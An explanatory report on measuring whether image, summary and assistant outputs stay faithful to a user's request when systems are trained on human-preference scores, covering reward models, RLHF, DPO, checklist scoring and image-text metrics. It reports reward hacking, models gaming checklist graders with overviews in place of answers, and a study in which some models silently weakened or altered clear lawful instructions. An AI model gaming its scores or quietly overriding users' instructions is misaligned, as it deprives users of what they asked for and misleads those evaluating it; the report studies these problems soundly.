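# Measuring faithfulness to the request when AI systems are optimized for appeal

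## What fidelity and appeal mean, and how systems are trained to please

Developers commonly train AI systems that generate images, summaries and answers, in part, on judgments of which outputs people like better, and users tend to prefer the resulting systems. But people can like an output that is not what the user asked for. A single judgment often mixes appeal with faithfulness to the request, so measuring them separately takes care.

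*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests an image-generation prompt for a dimly lit street with a faded, barely visible red double-decker bus. It compares two images from the same generator, one made from this prompt and a glossier one made from a plain caption of the scene. Both were scored against the dim prompt with HPSv3, a model that predicts how much people will like an image. The dim image scored 11.89 and the glossier one 14.56. A developer who trained a generator on these scores would be teaching it to favour the glossier image over the one that matches the prompt.

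Summaries can go wrong less visibly. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, give the example of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The trial concluded that 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week improved glycaemic control more than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without an effect on body mass index. The language model LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving glycaemic control in such patients. The summary reads well, but it omits the doses, the placebo comparison, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it adds a claim about safety that was not in the trial's conclusion.

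For example, a user whose father has just gone into hospital might ask an AI assistant what to pack for him and limit the answer to fifty words. The reply opens with sympathy, covers clothes, chargers and paperwork with a kind remark on each, and runs to two hundred words. Many readers would like it, but it ignores the limit.

### Request, fidelity and appeal

The request is what the user asked for in their own words, together with any source text or image they supplied. Fidelity is how well an output fulfills the request, whatever its other merits. When the user supplies a text, fidelity includes source faithfulness, meaning that nothing in the output contradicts the text or goes beyond it. Appeal is how much people like an output, or how highly a model standing in for them rates it.

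The dulaglutide summary fails on source faithfulness. The hospital reply has no source to be faithful to and may contain nothing false, but it still falls short on fidelity because length was part of the request. A request can also imply a length when the user gives no number. Under the rating instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human judgments on assistant responses, raters place each response on a scale from succinct to verbose based on what the prompt called for. A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question therefore counts as succinct, and two responses of the same length can get different ratings.

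Choosing to define fidelity by the user's own words sets a narrower standard than AI companies use when they describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) aims for requests to be read neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names "faithfulness to human intent" as one of five core values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company's explanation of that value, "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Intent is probably the better thing for an assistant to serve, but it is harder to score. Two scorers can check an output against the words of a request, but they may guess differently at the motive behind them. The drawback of the narrower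 standard is that a strict scorer will mark down an assistant that offers five synonyms for "happy".

### Truth, quality and safety

Fidelity to a source is different from truth. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of scientific papers with the original texts and counted a summary as an overgeneralization when it claimed more than the text did. They did not assess whether the papers' own conclusions were warranted. By that standard, a summary that repeats a paper's mistake is faithful, and silently correcting the mistake would make it truer but less faithful. One abstract in their sample reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain irregular heartbeat than avoiding it. A model's summary reported that coffee "does not significantly increase" such heartbeats. The present tense turns a finding about one group of participants into a claim about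 people in general, though that claim may well be correct.

This standard is strict, and a change of tense may not always mislead a reader. Peters and Chin-Yee grant that broad statements are sometimes warranted and can make science easier to follow, but they argue that a user who asks only for a summary has not asked the system to extend the findings. When a user asks a factual question without supplying a source, truth and fidelity are much closer, because the user is asking for a correct answer.

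Quality, meaning sharp focus, good composition or fluent prose, is a separate property, since a request can call for less of it, as the prompt for the dim street did. Scores that reward conventional quality can also undervalue work that nobody would call a failure. Guo and colleagues scored Edvard Munch's *The Scream* with HPSv3 and got 5.23, while typical polished-looking AI images score about 10 to 15.

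Fidelity is also different from safety. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison has low fidelity but has done the right thing. OpenAI treats harm minimization as separate from faithfulness to intent, and according to Newsroom America, honesty is another separate value, meaning truthfulness about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The exception for safety should stay small, however. Guo and colleagues distinguish content that directly harms or endangers someone from content that merely departs from norms of beauty or optimism, as a gloomy street does. Appeal can't replace a safety check either. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examines answers to clinical cases and finds that those preferred in side-by-side comparisons tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria, whether the case descriptions were short or long.

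### How appeal becomes a training target

Training for appeal usually starts with comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt and two outputs and marks the better one. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that developers prefer comparisons to grades because a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1, but can often say with confidence which of two is more accurate or more concise. The raters can be people, as in the open datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, or language models of roughly GPT-4's class, as in UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture (*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, 2026).

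A preference reward model is a model that developers train on such choices, so that it gives any output a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write x for the request, y₁ and y₂ for two outputs and r(x, y) for the score. The probability that a rater prefers y₁ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

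Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap makes the choice more certain. An exercise in Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses scores of 3.0 and 1.2, a gap of 1.8, which gives a probability of about 86% that the rater chooses the higher-scoring output. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it reduces the loss −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the output the rater chose and y⁻ is the one the rater rejected. In the example, the loss is about 0.15 if the rater chose the higher-scoring output and about 1.95 if the rater chose the other, so wrong predictions change the model much more than right ones.

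The formula uses only the difference between two scores. As Zhao points out, adding the same amount to the scores of all outputs for one request changes nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary for each request. A score of 12 for one prompt and 9 for another therefore does not by itself mean that the first output is better liked. The scores of the two street images can be compared because Guo and colleagues scored both against the same prompt.

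A more serious limit for fidelity is that one number has to represent everything the rater cared about. Zhao imagines two answers to a medical question, one cautious and open about uncertainty, the other shorter but missing a critical caveat. The rater picks the cautious one, but the label does not record how much the caution mattered or what the rater would have given up for brevity. The reward model has to infer these weights from many comparisons, and it may infer them badly where comparisons are few.

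Developers can use the score in several ways. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls a standard paradigm for aligning language models. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example responses, then train a reward model on comparisons. The generator then produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

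On its own, this last step can push the generator towards odd outputs that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the generator moves away from the model it started as. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, multiplied by a coefficient, β.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the odds of the chosen output over the rejected one, relative to the starting model's odds. The change in the generator's log-probability, multiplied by β, serves as the reward. Bista warns that because standard DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, it depends on how well that set covers the outputs that matter.

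Best-of-n selection leaves the generator as it is. The system draws n outputs for the same request, scores each one and delivers the highest.

A language model can replace the human rater in any of these methods and in evaluating the finished system. Developers show it the request and the outputs and ask which output is better. This is cheap and quick, but the model has its own biases. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews evidence that GPT-4, when used as a judge, tended to favour the longer of two answers of comparable quality.

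Each of these methods can be applied weakly or strongly, and this strength is called optimization pressure. With a KL penalty, lowering β raises the pressure quickly. Zhao derives the ideal solution to the penalized problem, in which an output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). If two outputs were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. Practical training only approximates this solution, but lowering β still adds pressure, as do more training steps or a larger n. Past some point, the score can keep rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls, which is called over-optimization or reward hacking. Bista cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found this in both reinforcement learning and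 best-of-n selection.

### What a preference score contains

A preference score reflects some fidelity as well as appeal. Raters normally see the request before they choose, and many will mark down a picture of a cat when the user asked for a dog. Training on the score can therefore make a system follow requests better. Guo and colleagues note that the common image scorers take the prompt into account, but that it is unclear how they weigh it when it conflicts with general taste.

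Their own experiment shows that two models built to predict what people like can differ widely in how much they favor fidelity to the prompt. They had a model rewrite each of 300 ordinary captions as a prompt for a deliberately unattractive image, then gave reward models the new prompt with two images, one generated from each version. The model that rewrote the captions also judged which image fitted the new prompt better, and its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. PickScore, a reward model trained on users' choices between images, agreed with it 85% of the time. HPSv3 agreed 38% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. BLIP-L, which matches images to text and has had no preference training, reached 96.5%, so the prompts were not simply too hard to understand. Because the experiment deliberately set taste against the request, these percentages do not carry over to ordinary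 prompts, where the more attractive image may also be the more faithful one.

The evidence for text looks similarly mixed. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on fine-tuning assistants to users' preferences, the fine-tuned models wrote first replies that were 71 characters longer on average, and length predicted how well people rated a model. But with length held constant, the strongest predictor was how specific the replies were. A specific reply often addresses what the user asked, but it may not.

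Whether appeal and fidelity conflict is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the kind of request. If a generator tends to produce cheerful beach scenes, there is little risk for a user who wants a cheerful beach at sunset. The risk is greater when people dislike what the request calls for or do not check whether they got it, because optimizing for a score can harm a goal that the score leaves out when the two conflict.

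A fault in a popular system does not show that training it to please caused the fault. Peters and Chin-Yee plausibly suggest that raters may favour confident, broadly applicable responses and so teach models to overgeneralize, but they compared finished models that also differed in many other ways. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to give warmer responses and found error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than in the originals. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) reply in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that further training in a neutral tone also made models less reliable, and they blame the mismatch between training data and test tasks. Both teams mainly studied reliability, which is closer to truth than to fidelity, but the same objection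 applies to any claim that training a system to please reduced its fidelity.

A loss of fidelity counts as crowding out only if optimizing for appeal caused it. Showing this requires a matched control, a system as similar as possible that was not optimized for appeal. A low fidelity score alone proves little, because the generator may have been unable to draw a dim street even before that optimization. The question is whether crowding out occurs in image generation, summarization and assistant responses, and how much optimization pressure it takes.

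## Turning a request into requirements that can be checked

Before anyone can judge whether a system has lost fidelity to a request, someone has to write down what the user asked for, usually as a checklist of yes/no questions with one question per requirement. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) produced checklists for 130,000 user requests and defined a response as acceptable if and only if the answer to every question is yes.

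Writing a checklist involves splitting the request into individual conditions, marking those that depend on others, adding what the request implies but doesn't state, resolving conflicts and weighting each condition. A language model can do much of this work, but the choices made in these steps affect the final score.

### Splitting the request

Suppose a user asks an image generator for "a brown dog on a red sofa, with no people in the room". Six questions can check the image against this request: Is there a dog? Is it brown? Is there a sofa? Is it red? Is the dog on the sofa? Is the room free of people? The single question "Is there a brown dog on a red sofa?" is a poor substitute, because a "no" could mean a black dog, a blue sofa or no dog at all.

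*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu et al., 2023) gives rules for writing such questions from image prompts. Each question should cover the smallest unit of meaning, and together the questions should cover everything in the prompt and nothing else. Duplicate questions distort the score. For example, "Is there a motorcycle?" and "What type of vehicle is this?" test the same fact, so an image with the wrong vehicle loses points twice.

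In Cho and colleagues' method, a language model first breaks the prompt into small pieces, such as an object, an attribute with its object, or a relation between two objects. It then turns each piece into a question and lists which questions depend on which. Experts who checked the results for 30 prompts judged 96.5% of the questions to be about a single fact, compared with 78.5% for TIFA and 3.9% for VQ²A, two earlier methods. Some questions still could not be checked. For example, one prompt described giraffes in "their enclosure", but a picture cannot show whether the enclosure is theirs. Cho and colleagues would exclude such details.

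### Requirements that depend on others

Some questions make sense only if the answer to another is yes. Cho and colleagues found that models that answer questions about images may answer no to "Is there a motorcycle?" and yes to "Is the motorcycle blue?". To prevent this, they arrange the questions in a dependency graph, which links each question to those that depend on it. If the answer to the first question is no, the grader skips the second and anything that depends on it. In the sofa picture, the dog's colour depends on there being a dog, and its position depends on there being both a dog and a sofa.

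Someone still has to decide how skipped questions affect the score. Suppose a picture shows a red sofa in an empty room, with no dog. It meets three of the six requirements and fails one, and the grader skips the other two, the dog's colour and position. If skipped questions are left out of the total, the picture scores three out of four, or 75%. A picture of a black dog on the floor beside the red sofa meets four of the six requirements and scores 67%, so leaving the dog out scores higher than drawing it badly. Counting skipped requirements as unmet removes this incentive, since the picture without a dog then scores 50%. A "yes" about the dog's colour should therefore count only if there is a dog, but the requirement should stay in the total either way.

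### Getting a model to write the checklist

Viswanathan and colleagues compared two ways of extracting a checklist. The direct method asks a language model to list the requirements in a request. The candidate-based method first collects answers of varying quality, in their case from four fairly small models, then asks a larger model to list every way such answers could fail. Listing failures fits their view of a requirement as anything in an instruction whose absence makes a response fail. A flawed answer can also reveal a requirement that is easy to miss in the request.

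Raters scored both kinds of checklist by hand for 50 requests. Candidate-based checklists scored 90 for atomicity (each question tests one thing), compared with 68 for direct checklists. They also scored higher for comprehensiveness, 82 to 74, and were slightly more objective. Direct checklists stayed marginally closer to what the request entailed. Overall, the raters preferred the candidate-based checklist for 56% of requests and the direct one for 38%.

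GPT-4o, rating checklists for 500 requests, also preferred the candidate-based ones overall, by 51.2% to 40.6%. But its atomicity ratings were almost the same for both kinds, and it rated the candidate-based checklists as less comprehensive, at 64.8 against 69.2. The claim that flawed answers help a model find more requirements therefore rests on 50 requests from the easier part of one test set. The method can also bias a comparison between two systems. A checklist built from one system's mistakes will be good at catching that system's mistakes, so the flawed answers should come equally from both systems or from neither.

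Sample answers can also bring appeal into the checklist. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show a model a preferred and a rejected answer and ask it for criteria that explain the preference. They usefully separate "hard rules", which the prompt states, from "principles", which are implied qualities such as sound reasoning or a coherent style. They then discard any set of criteria that does not lead a model to pick the originally preferred answer. This makes sense for building a better reward model, which is their purpose, but it would be circular as a way of measuring faithfulness. If raters had preferred a long, friendly answer that broke a word limit, a checklist that enforced the limit might be discarded for disagreeing with them.

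### Letter and intent

A checklist made only of stated conditions sometimes misses requirements the user implied. In the previous edition of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) assumes that a user who pastes in only an error message is hoping for an explanation. A workable test for including an implied quality is whether an answer without it would fail to do the job. A birthday message for a grandmother fails if it doesn't suit a grandmother, but it can do its job without rhyming, even if people like rhymes.

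The October 2026 edition, which includes faithfulness to intent among its core values, also limits how far a model may go beyond the user's words. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI criticizes a model that "follows instructions only literally, or optimizes for immediate approval", and also one that "privately decides" what someone really wants. Its example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. A fidelity checklist would therefore pass an angry draft, with or without a note suggesting that the user sleep on it, but fail one that the model had softened without telling the user.

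Some models often change a request without saying so. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, tested 15 models on 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing a personnel policy. A model could suggest changes if it kept them clearly separate from the main draft. Claude Opus 5.5 altered or weakened instructions without flagging it in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, against 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. These figures don't show why the models did it, and overriding a client's payment terms is hardly a way to seek approval. But a checklist must be specific enough to catch such changes. If the request was for 90 days to pay, the checklist must include that number, because a contract with a different deadline would still include payment terms.

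Instructions can also conflict. If a user asks for 200 words and later says to keep it under 100, only the later limit belongs on the checklist. OpenAI treats successive messages from the same person the same way. If one message asks for two incompatible things, no output can meet every requirement, so it is best to drop the request from the test or accept either reading. A user's request can also conflict with the instructions of an app's developer. In OpenAI's example, a developer tells an algebra tutor to offer only hints, but the student demands the full solution. OpenAI wants the tutor to give a hint. That is the right response even though it doesn't meet the student's request, so such cases should be left out of the fidelity score, as should refusals on safety grounds.

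Many requests leave things open. "A dog on a sofa" doesn't specify a breed, so a greyhound and a poodle are equally faithful, and a system can choose whichever people like better. "A picture of a bat" has two meanings, and unless the context settles which one is meant, a checklist should accept either the animal or the baseball bat. When the user's intent is unclear, OpenAI's earlier edition recommends an answer that works under several readings, or a safe guess with the assumptions stated, and a checklist should accept both. If two careful people still disagree, for instance over whether "a word that means happy" allows five words, they can score the outputs under both readings and see whether the comparison changes.

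### Grading each requirement

Viswanathan and colleagues have a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge a response against one question at a time and give a score from 0 to 100. The score varies between runs, so they draw 25 scores and take the mean. Language models are unreliable at tasks such as checking whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. For these, a model also writes a small program, but only when it is highly confident that a program can settle the question exactly. The program's result counts as 0 or 100, and the requirement's score is the average of this and the judge's mean. Each requirement also has a weight from 0 to 100, which a model sets when it writes the checklist. If sᵢ is the score for requirement i and wᵢ its weight, the response as a whole scores

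S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The program and the judge can correct each other. One request in the data asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and one reply was a jumble of several languages. The program gave it 100 and the judge gave it 0. A judge working without a checklist had also given it 100.

Averaging the program's score with the judge's is less suitable when the program is clearly right. If a reply has sixty words and the limit was fifty, the program returns 0, but a judge that cannot count might give 80, so the requirement scores 40 even though the reply broke the limit. For measuring fidelity, it is better to use a reliable word count alone. Other requirements need a cut-off that turns the judge's average into a yes or a no, and the evaluator should set it before seeing the results.

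Repeated judging takes a lot of computing time at scale. Grading the responses for training took 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end processors when the team drew 25 scores per requirement, and 40 hours when it drew five. A test with a few hundred requests would take far less time.

A checklist score can be over-optimized too. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that models trained to score well on checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. For example, a model asked for a retirement toast that mentions a colleague's garden and ends with a joke might describe a toast that would open with the garden and close with a joke. A judge asked only whether the response mentions the garden and ends with a joke could answer yes to both questions.

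Their remedy was to add one requirement to every checklist, with the full weight of 100. The response must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and match the context in tone, whether professional, friendly, formal or neutral. This helps keep training from going wrong, but it combines several conditions in one question, which breaks the rule of testing one thing at a time. The part about tone also comes close to measuring appeal. A fidelity checklist could instead check whether every output is what the user requested, and include tone only where the request calls for it.

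### Three ways of adding up the answers

Once each requirement has been marked yes or no, three common methods combine the results into a score. The share met is the number of requirements met divided by the total number of requirements. The weighted share is the sum of the weights of the met requirements divided by the sum of all the weights. The all-or-nothing score is 1 if the output meets every requirement and 0 otherwise.

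These invented examples compare outputs from two systems, A and B. The first request is the one for the dog on the sofa. A draws a black dog on a blue sofa in an empty room, and B draws a brown dog on a red sofa with a smiling child beside it. In the second request, a user supplies a report on a twelve-week migraine trial and asks for a summary of at most fifty words that includes the trial's length and the side effects. A does all of this, while B adds that the drug is safe for long-term use, which the report does not claim. The third request is for three vegetarian dinners that take under thirty minutes, in a numbered list with no introduction. A writes an introduction and describes five suitable dinners in paragraphs. B gives a neat list of three quick dinners, but one contains bacon.

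| Request | Requirement | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | There is a dog | 100 | yes | yes |
| | The dog is brown | 40 | no | yes |
| | There is a sofa | 70 | yes | yes |
| | The sofa is red | 30 | no | yes |
| | The dog is on the sofa | 60 | yes | yes |
| | There are no people | 100 | yes | no |
| Summary | It gives the main result | 100 | yes | yes |
| | The report supports everything in it | 100 | yes | no |
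| | It has at most fifty words | 50 | yes | yes |
| | It gives the length of the trial | 50 | yes | yes |
| | It gives the side effects | 50 | yes | yes |
| Dinners | It suggests dinners | 100 | yes | yes |
| | There are exactly three | 60 | no | yes |
| | All are vegetarian | 100 | yes | no |
| | Each takes under thirty minutes | 80 | yes | yes |
| | They are in a numbered list | 30 | no | yes |
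| | There is no introduction | 30 | no | yes |

For the image, A meets four of six requirements, or 67%. The weights add up to 400, and A loses 40 for the dog's colour and 30 for the sofa's, so its weighted share is 330 out of 400, or 82.5%. B meets five of six, or 83%, but it loses 100 for its one failure, so its weighted share is 75%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| | Share met, A / B | Weighted share, A / B | All-or-nothing, A / B |
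|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 67% / 83% | 82.5% / 75% | 0 / 0 |
| Summary | 100% / 80% | 100% / 71% | 1 / 0 |
| Dinners | 50% / 83% | 70% / 75% | 0 / 0 |
| Average | 72% / 82% | 84% / 74% | 33% / 0% |

On the image request, B leads on share met, A leads on weighted share, and they tie on the all-or-nothing score. Averaged over the three requests, B leads on share met and A leads on the other two measures.

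The share met counts breaking the introduction rule the same as including a slice of bacon, and it changes if someone splits one requirement into two. Weights solve the first problem, but they are a matter of judgment. B's image would also win on the weighted share if the ban on people had a weight below 70. A weight also can't act as a veto, so B still scores higher on the dinners, even though a vegetarian would probably prefer A's rambling reply.

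Under the all-or-nothing score, a response fails if it misses any requirement, which matches Viswanathan and colleagues' definition of an acceptable response. But a near miss scores the same as a complete failure, and longer checklists are harder to pass. A system that meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all of them on 77% of requests with five requirements and on 60% of requests with ten. All-or-nothing rates are therefore comparable only between systems tested on the same checklists.

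Published results show the same kind of reversal on a much smaller scale. Viswanathan and colleagues tested several versions of one model on FollowBench, a set of instructions with added constraints. A version trained on a larger model's answers met 81.4% of the constraints on average, and a version trained with a preference reward model called ArmoRM met 81.2%. But the first version met every constraint in 69.9% of its responses, and the second did so in 70.4%. These gaps are too small to show that either version was better, but an evaluator could still pick the measure that favours a preferred conclusion. Evaluators should therefore fix both the measure and the weights before anyone sees the outputs.

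## Scoring whether an image shows what was asked for

People can answer a checklist of questions about whether a picture matches a request, and automatic methods try to match their answers. But comparing two image generators can take thousands of pictures, so developers usually use another model to check them. CLIPScore compares the whole picture with the whole prompt, TIFA and similar methods use a question about each detail, VQAScore uses one question about the whole prompt, and GenEval uses an object detector. Each misses things that a person would notice immediately.

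### How the scores work

CLIPScore began as a way of judging captions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted to rate a machine-written caption without needing human captions to compare it with. They used CLIP, a model that had learned from 400 million captioned images to turn any image or text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Its training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes mismatched ones apart. For a text vector c and an image vector v, the score is

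CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0).

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In practice, Hessel and colleagues saw values between about 0 and 0.4, so they multiplied the cosine by 2.5 to spread the scores from 0 to 1.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, split the comparison into questions. A language model lists the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each. For "a photo of three dogs", the element "three" gives "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?". A second language model tries to answer from the prompt alone, and the method drops any question on which the two models disagree. A visual question answering (VQA) model, which takes a picture and a question about it, then answers the rest. With N questions, the score is

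TIFA = (answers from the picture that match the expected answer) / N.

The Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) of Cho and colleagues uses only yes/no questions, treats "yes" as the right answer to all of them, and gives no credit for details of an object that is missing. A later variant, Soft-TIFA, comes from Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*. It replaces right and wrong with pᵢ, the probability that the VQA model gives to the expected answer, and averages in one of two ways:

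arithmetic mean = (p₁ + … + p_N) / N, geometric mean = (p₁ × … × p_N)^(1/N).

If six details each score 0.95 and a seventh scores 0.10, the arithmetic mean is 0.83 and the geometric mean is 0.69. The arithmetic mean resembles the share of requirements met. The geometric mean is closer to an all-or-nothing score, because one clear failure lowers it much more.

VQAScore does without the list of questions. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, put the whole prompt into a single question and read off the probability of a "yes":

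VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '[prompt]'? Please answer yes or no.").

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses an object detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The detector draws a box round each object it finds. Software counts the boxes and uses their coordinates to determine whether one object is above, below, left or right of another, while CLIP classifies each object's colour. An image scores 1 if it passes every check its prompt calls for and 0 otherwise.

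### One prompt, two pictures

Suppose a user asks for "two brown dogs on a red sofa, with no people in the room". One picture shows exactly that, and a second is the same except for a smiling child beside the dogs. The table shows how the two might score. The cosines and VQAScore probabilities are invented, and the rest are based on the assumption that the models interpret both pictures correctly.

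| Score | No people | With a child |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (cosines of 0.30 and 0.32) | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| TIFA's rule, expected answers taken from the prompt | 100% | 86% |
| DSG's rule, "yes" always expected | 86% | 100% |
| VQAScore | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| GenEval's checks | pass | pass |

CLIPScore can favour the wrong picture because the prompt contains the word "people" and the picture contains a person. The two question-based rows use seven questions: whether there are dogs, whether there are two, whether they are brown, whether there is a sofa, whether it is red, whether the dogs are on it, and whether there are people in the room. The right answer to the last question is "no", so a rule that always expects "yes" costs the faithful picture a point and gives one to the other picture. Asking "Is the room free of people?" would solve this, provided that the question writer phrases it that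 way and the VQA model answers it correctly.

VQAScore keeps the word "no" in its question, so a good model can take it into account, but a score of 0.15 does not show what went wrong. GenEval does not check for absence, so the child does not affect its score. It also lacks the relation "on", and its position rule has trouble with overlapping objects. Kamath and colleagues point out that a correct picture of a suitcase under a table would probably fail because the objects' bounding boxes overlap too much.

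### Word order, counts and negation

Lin and colleagues describe CLIP's text encoder as a "bag of words" that confuses "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". Winoground tests for this confusion with 400 puzzles, each with two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A score passes a puzzle if it matches each caption to the right picture and each picture to the right caption. Guessing passes 16.7% of the time, people pass 85.5% of the time, and CLIPScore passed 7.8% of the time. CLIPScore can do worse than guessing because a score that prefers the same picture for both captions always fails.

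Splitting the prompt into questions can lose word order too. Lin and colleagues gave DSG the prompt "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily". DSG produced questions such as "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?", which would get the same answers if the two people swapped moods.

*DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent comparison because it runs the competing methods on the same vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B. On Winoground, VQAScore solved 75.5% of the puzzles, Soft-TIFA 64.8% and DSG 44.5%. *DEPICT* also measures agreement with human ratings on GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts from graphic designers, using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

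| Prompts that involve | DSG | Soft-TIFA | VQAScore | DEPICT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Counting | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Comparison | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Negation | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

All four methods do worse on counting than on spatial relations, and Soft-TIFA does very poorly on negation. In another test, each method had to pick the right caption for a photograph from four options. When the right caption was a negative one, such as "a kitchen with no people", Soft-TIFA picked it less than 3% of the time and VQAScore picked it 84% of the time.

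Ramos and colleagues rightly blame the rule that the correct answer is always "yes", but their set-up made the rule look especially bad. They ran Soft-TIFA on their own questions and told the question writer to phrase every one positively, which rules out wordings like "Is the room free of people?". DSG generated its own questions and still did poorly, partly because its first step often extracted nothing from a negative caption.

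DEPICT's remedy is to answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt alone, and to reward agreement. If p is the probability of "yes" from the picture and q the probability of "yes" from the prompt, and "yes" and "no" are the only answers, a question scores

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For "Are there people in the room?", the prompt about the dogs might give q = 0.02. An image of an empty room (p = 0.03) then scores 0.95, and one with a child in the room (p = 0.97) scores 0.05. Questions that the prompt leaves open count for less. DEPICT averages the result with a VQAScore-type score for the whole prompt. Because the same model gives both answers, a mistake it makes both times will look like agreement.

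Generators struggle with the same skills. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 configurations of current image generators on 2,000 general prompts in English and Chinese, and found that negation and counting were consistently the weakest areas. A low score on such a prompt may therefore mean that the picture doesn't match the prompt, or that the scorer misread a picture that does. The simplest way to find out which is to have a person check a few dozen pictures.

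### How far the scores agree with people

Early evidence was mixed on whether TIFA and similar methods improved on CLIPScore. Hu and colleagues reported a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.60 for TIFA and 0.33 for CLIPScore. But Saxon and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, tested whether the metrics ranked images in the order expected from their errors, and found that TIFA, DSG and similar methods did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on a hard set of natural generator errors.

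Ramos and colleagues did not repeat that test, but the gap on GenAI-Bench is now wide. VQAScore reaches 0.70 with Qwen3.5-27B, while they cite 0.17 for CLIPScore. DEPICT reaches 0.72, and its lead over the best older method exceeds the margin of error on GenAI-Bench but not on two other benchmarks.

The choice of vision-language model can matter as much as the choice of score. Across the eleven models that Ramos and colleagues tried, VQAScore's correlation on GenAI-Bench ranged from 0.46 to 0.72. Newer models are not always better, and Qwen3.8-27B did worse than Qwen3.5-27B with nearly every method. A published VQAScore therefore means little unless the evaluator names the model used to compute it.

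As another check on the scores, Liang and colleagues had experts compare two pictures from different generators for each of their 2,000 general prompts. The experts said which picture fitted the prompt better, or called a tie. VQAScore matched the experts' verdict in 65% of the cases where it picked a winner. A weighted checklist matched it in 66%. A reasoning judge, which writes a review of the picture and deducts points from a ten-point scale, matched it in 71%. Liang and colleagues had trained the reasoning judge on expert reviews and kept the version that agreed best with people, which may explain some of its lead.

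The same scores did much better at ranking whole systems. When Liang and colleagues averaged over all the prompts and ranked 16 generators, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.87 for both VQAScore and the checklist, and 0.91 for the reasoning judge. Averaging largely cancels random errors on single pictures, but best-of-n selection depends on single verdicts, which are wrong about a third of the time.

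No scoring method can correct errors caused by faulty prompts. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the prompt asks for a white tennis ball but also for visible "yellow felt fibers", and a generator could hardly satisfy both. GPT-Image-2 produced a yellow-green ball. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge of ordinary tennis balls overrode the instruction, but the example is weak evidence about fidelity because the prompt itself asked for yellow.

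### Why several scores may count as one

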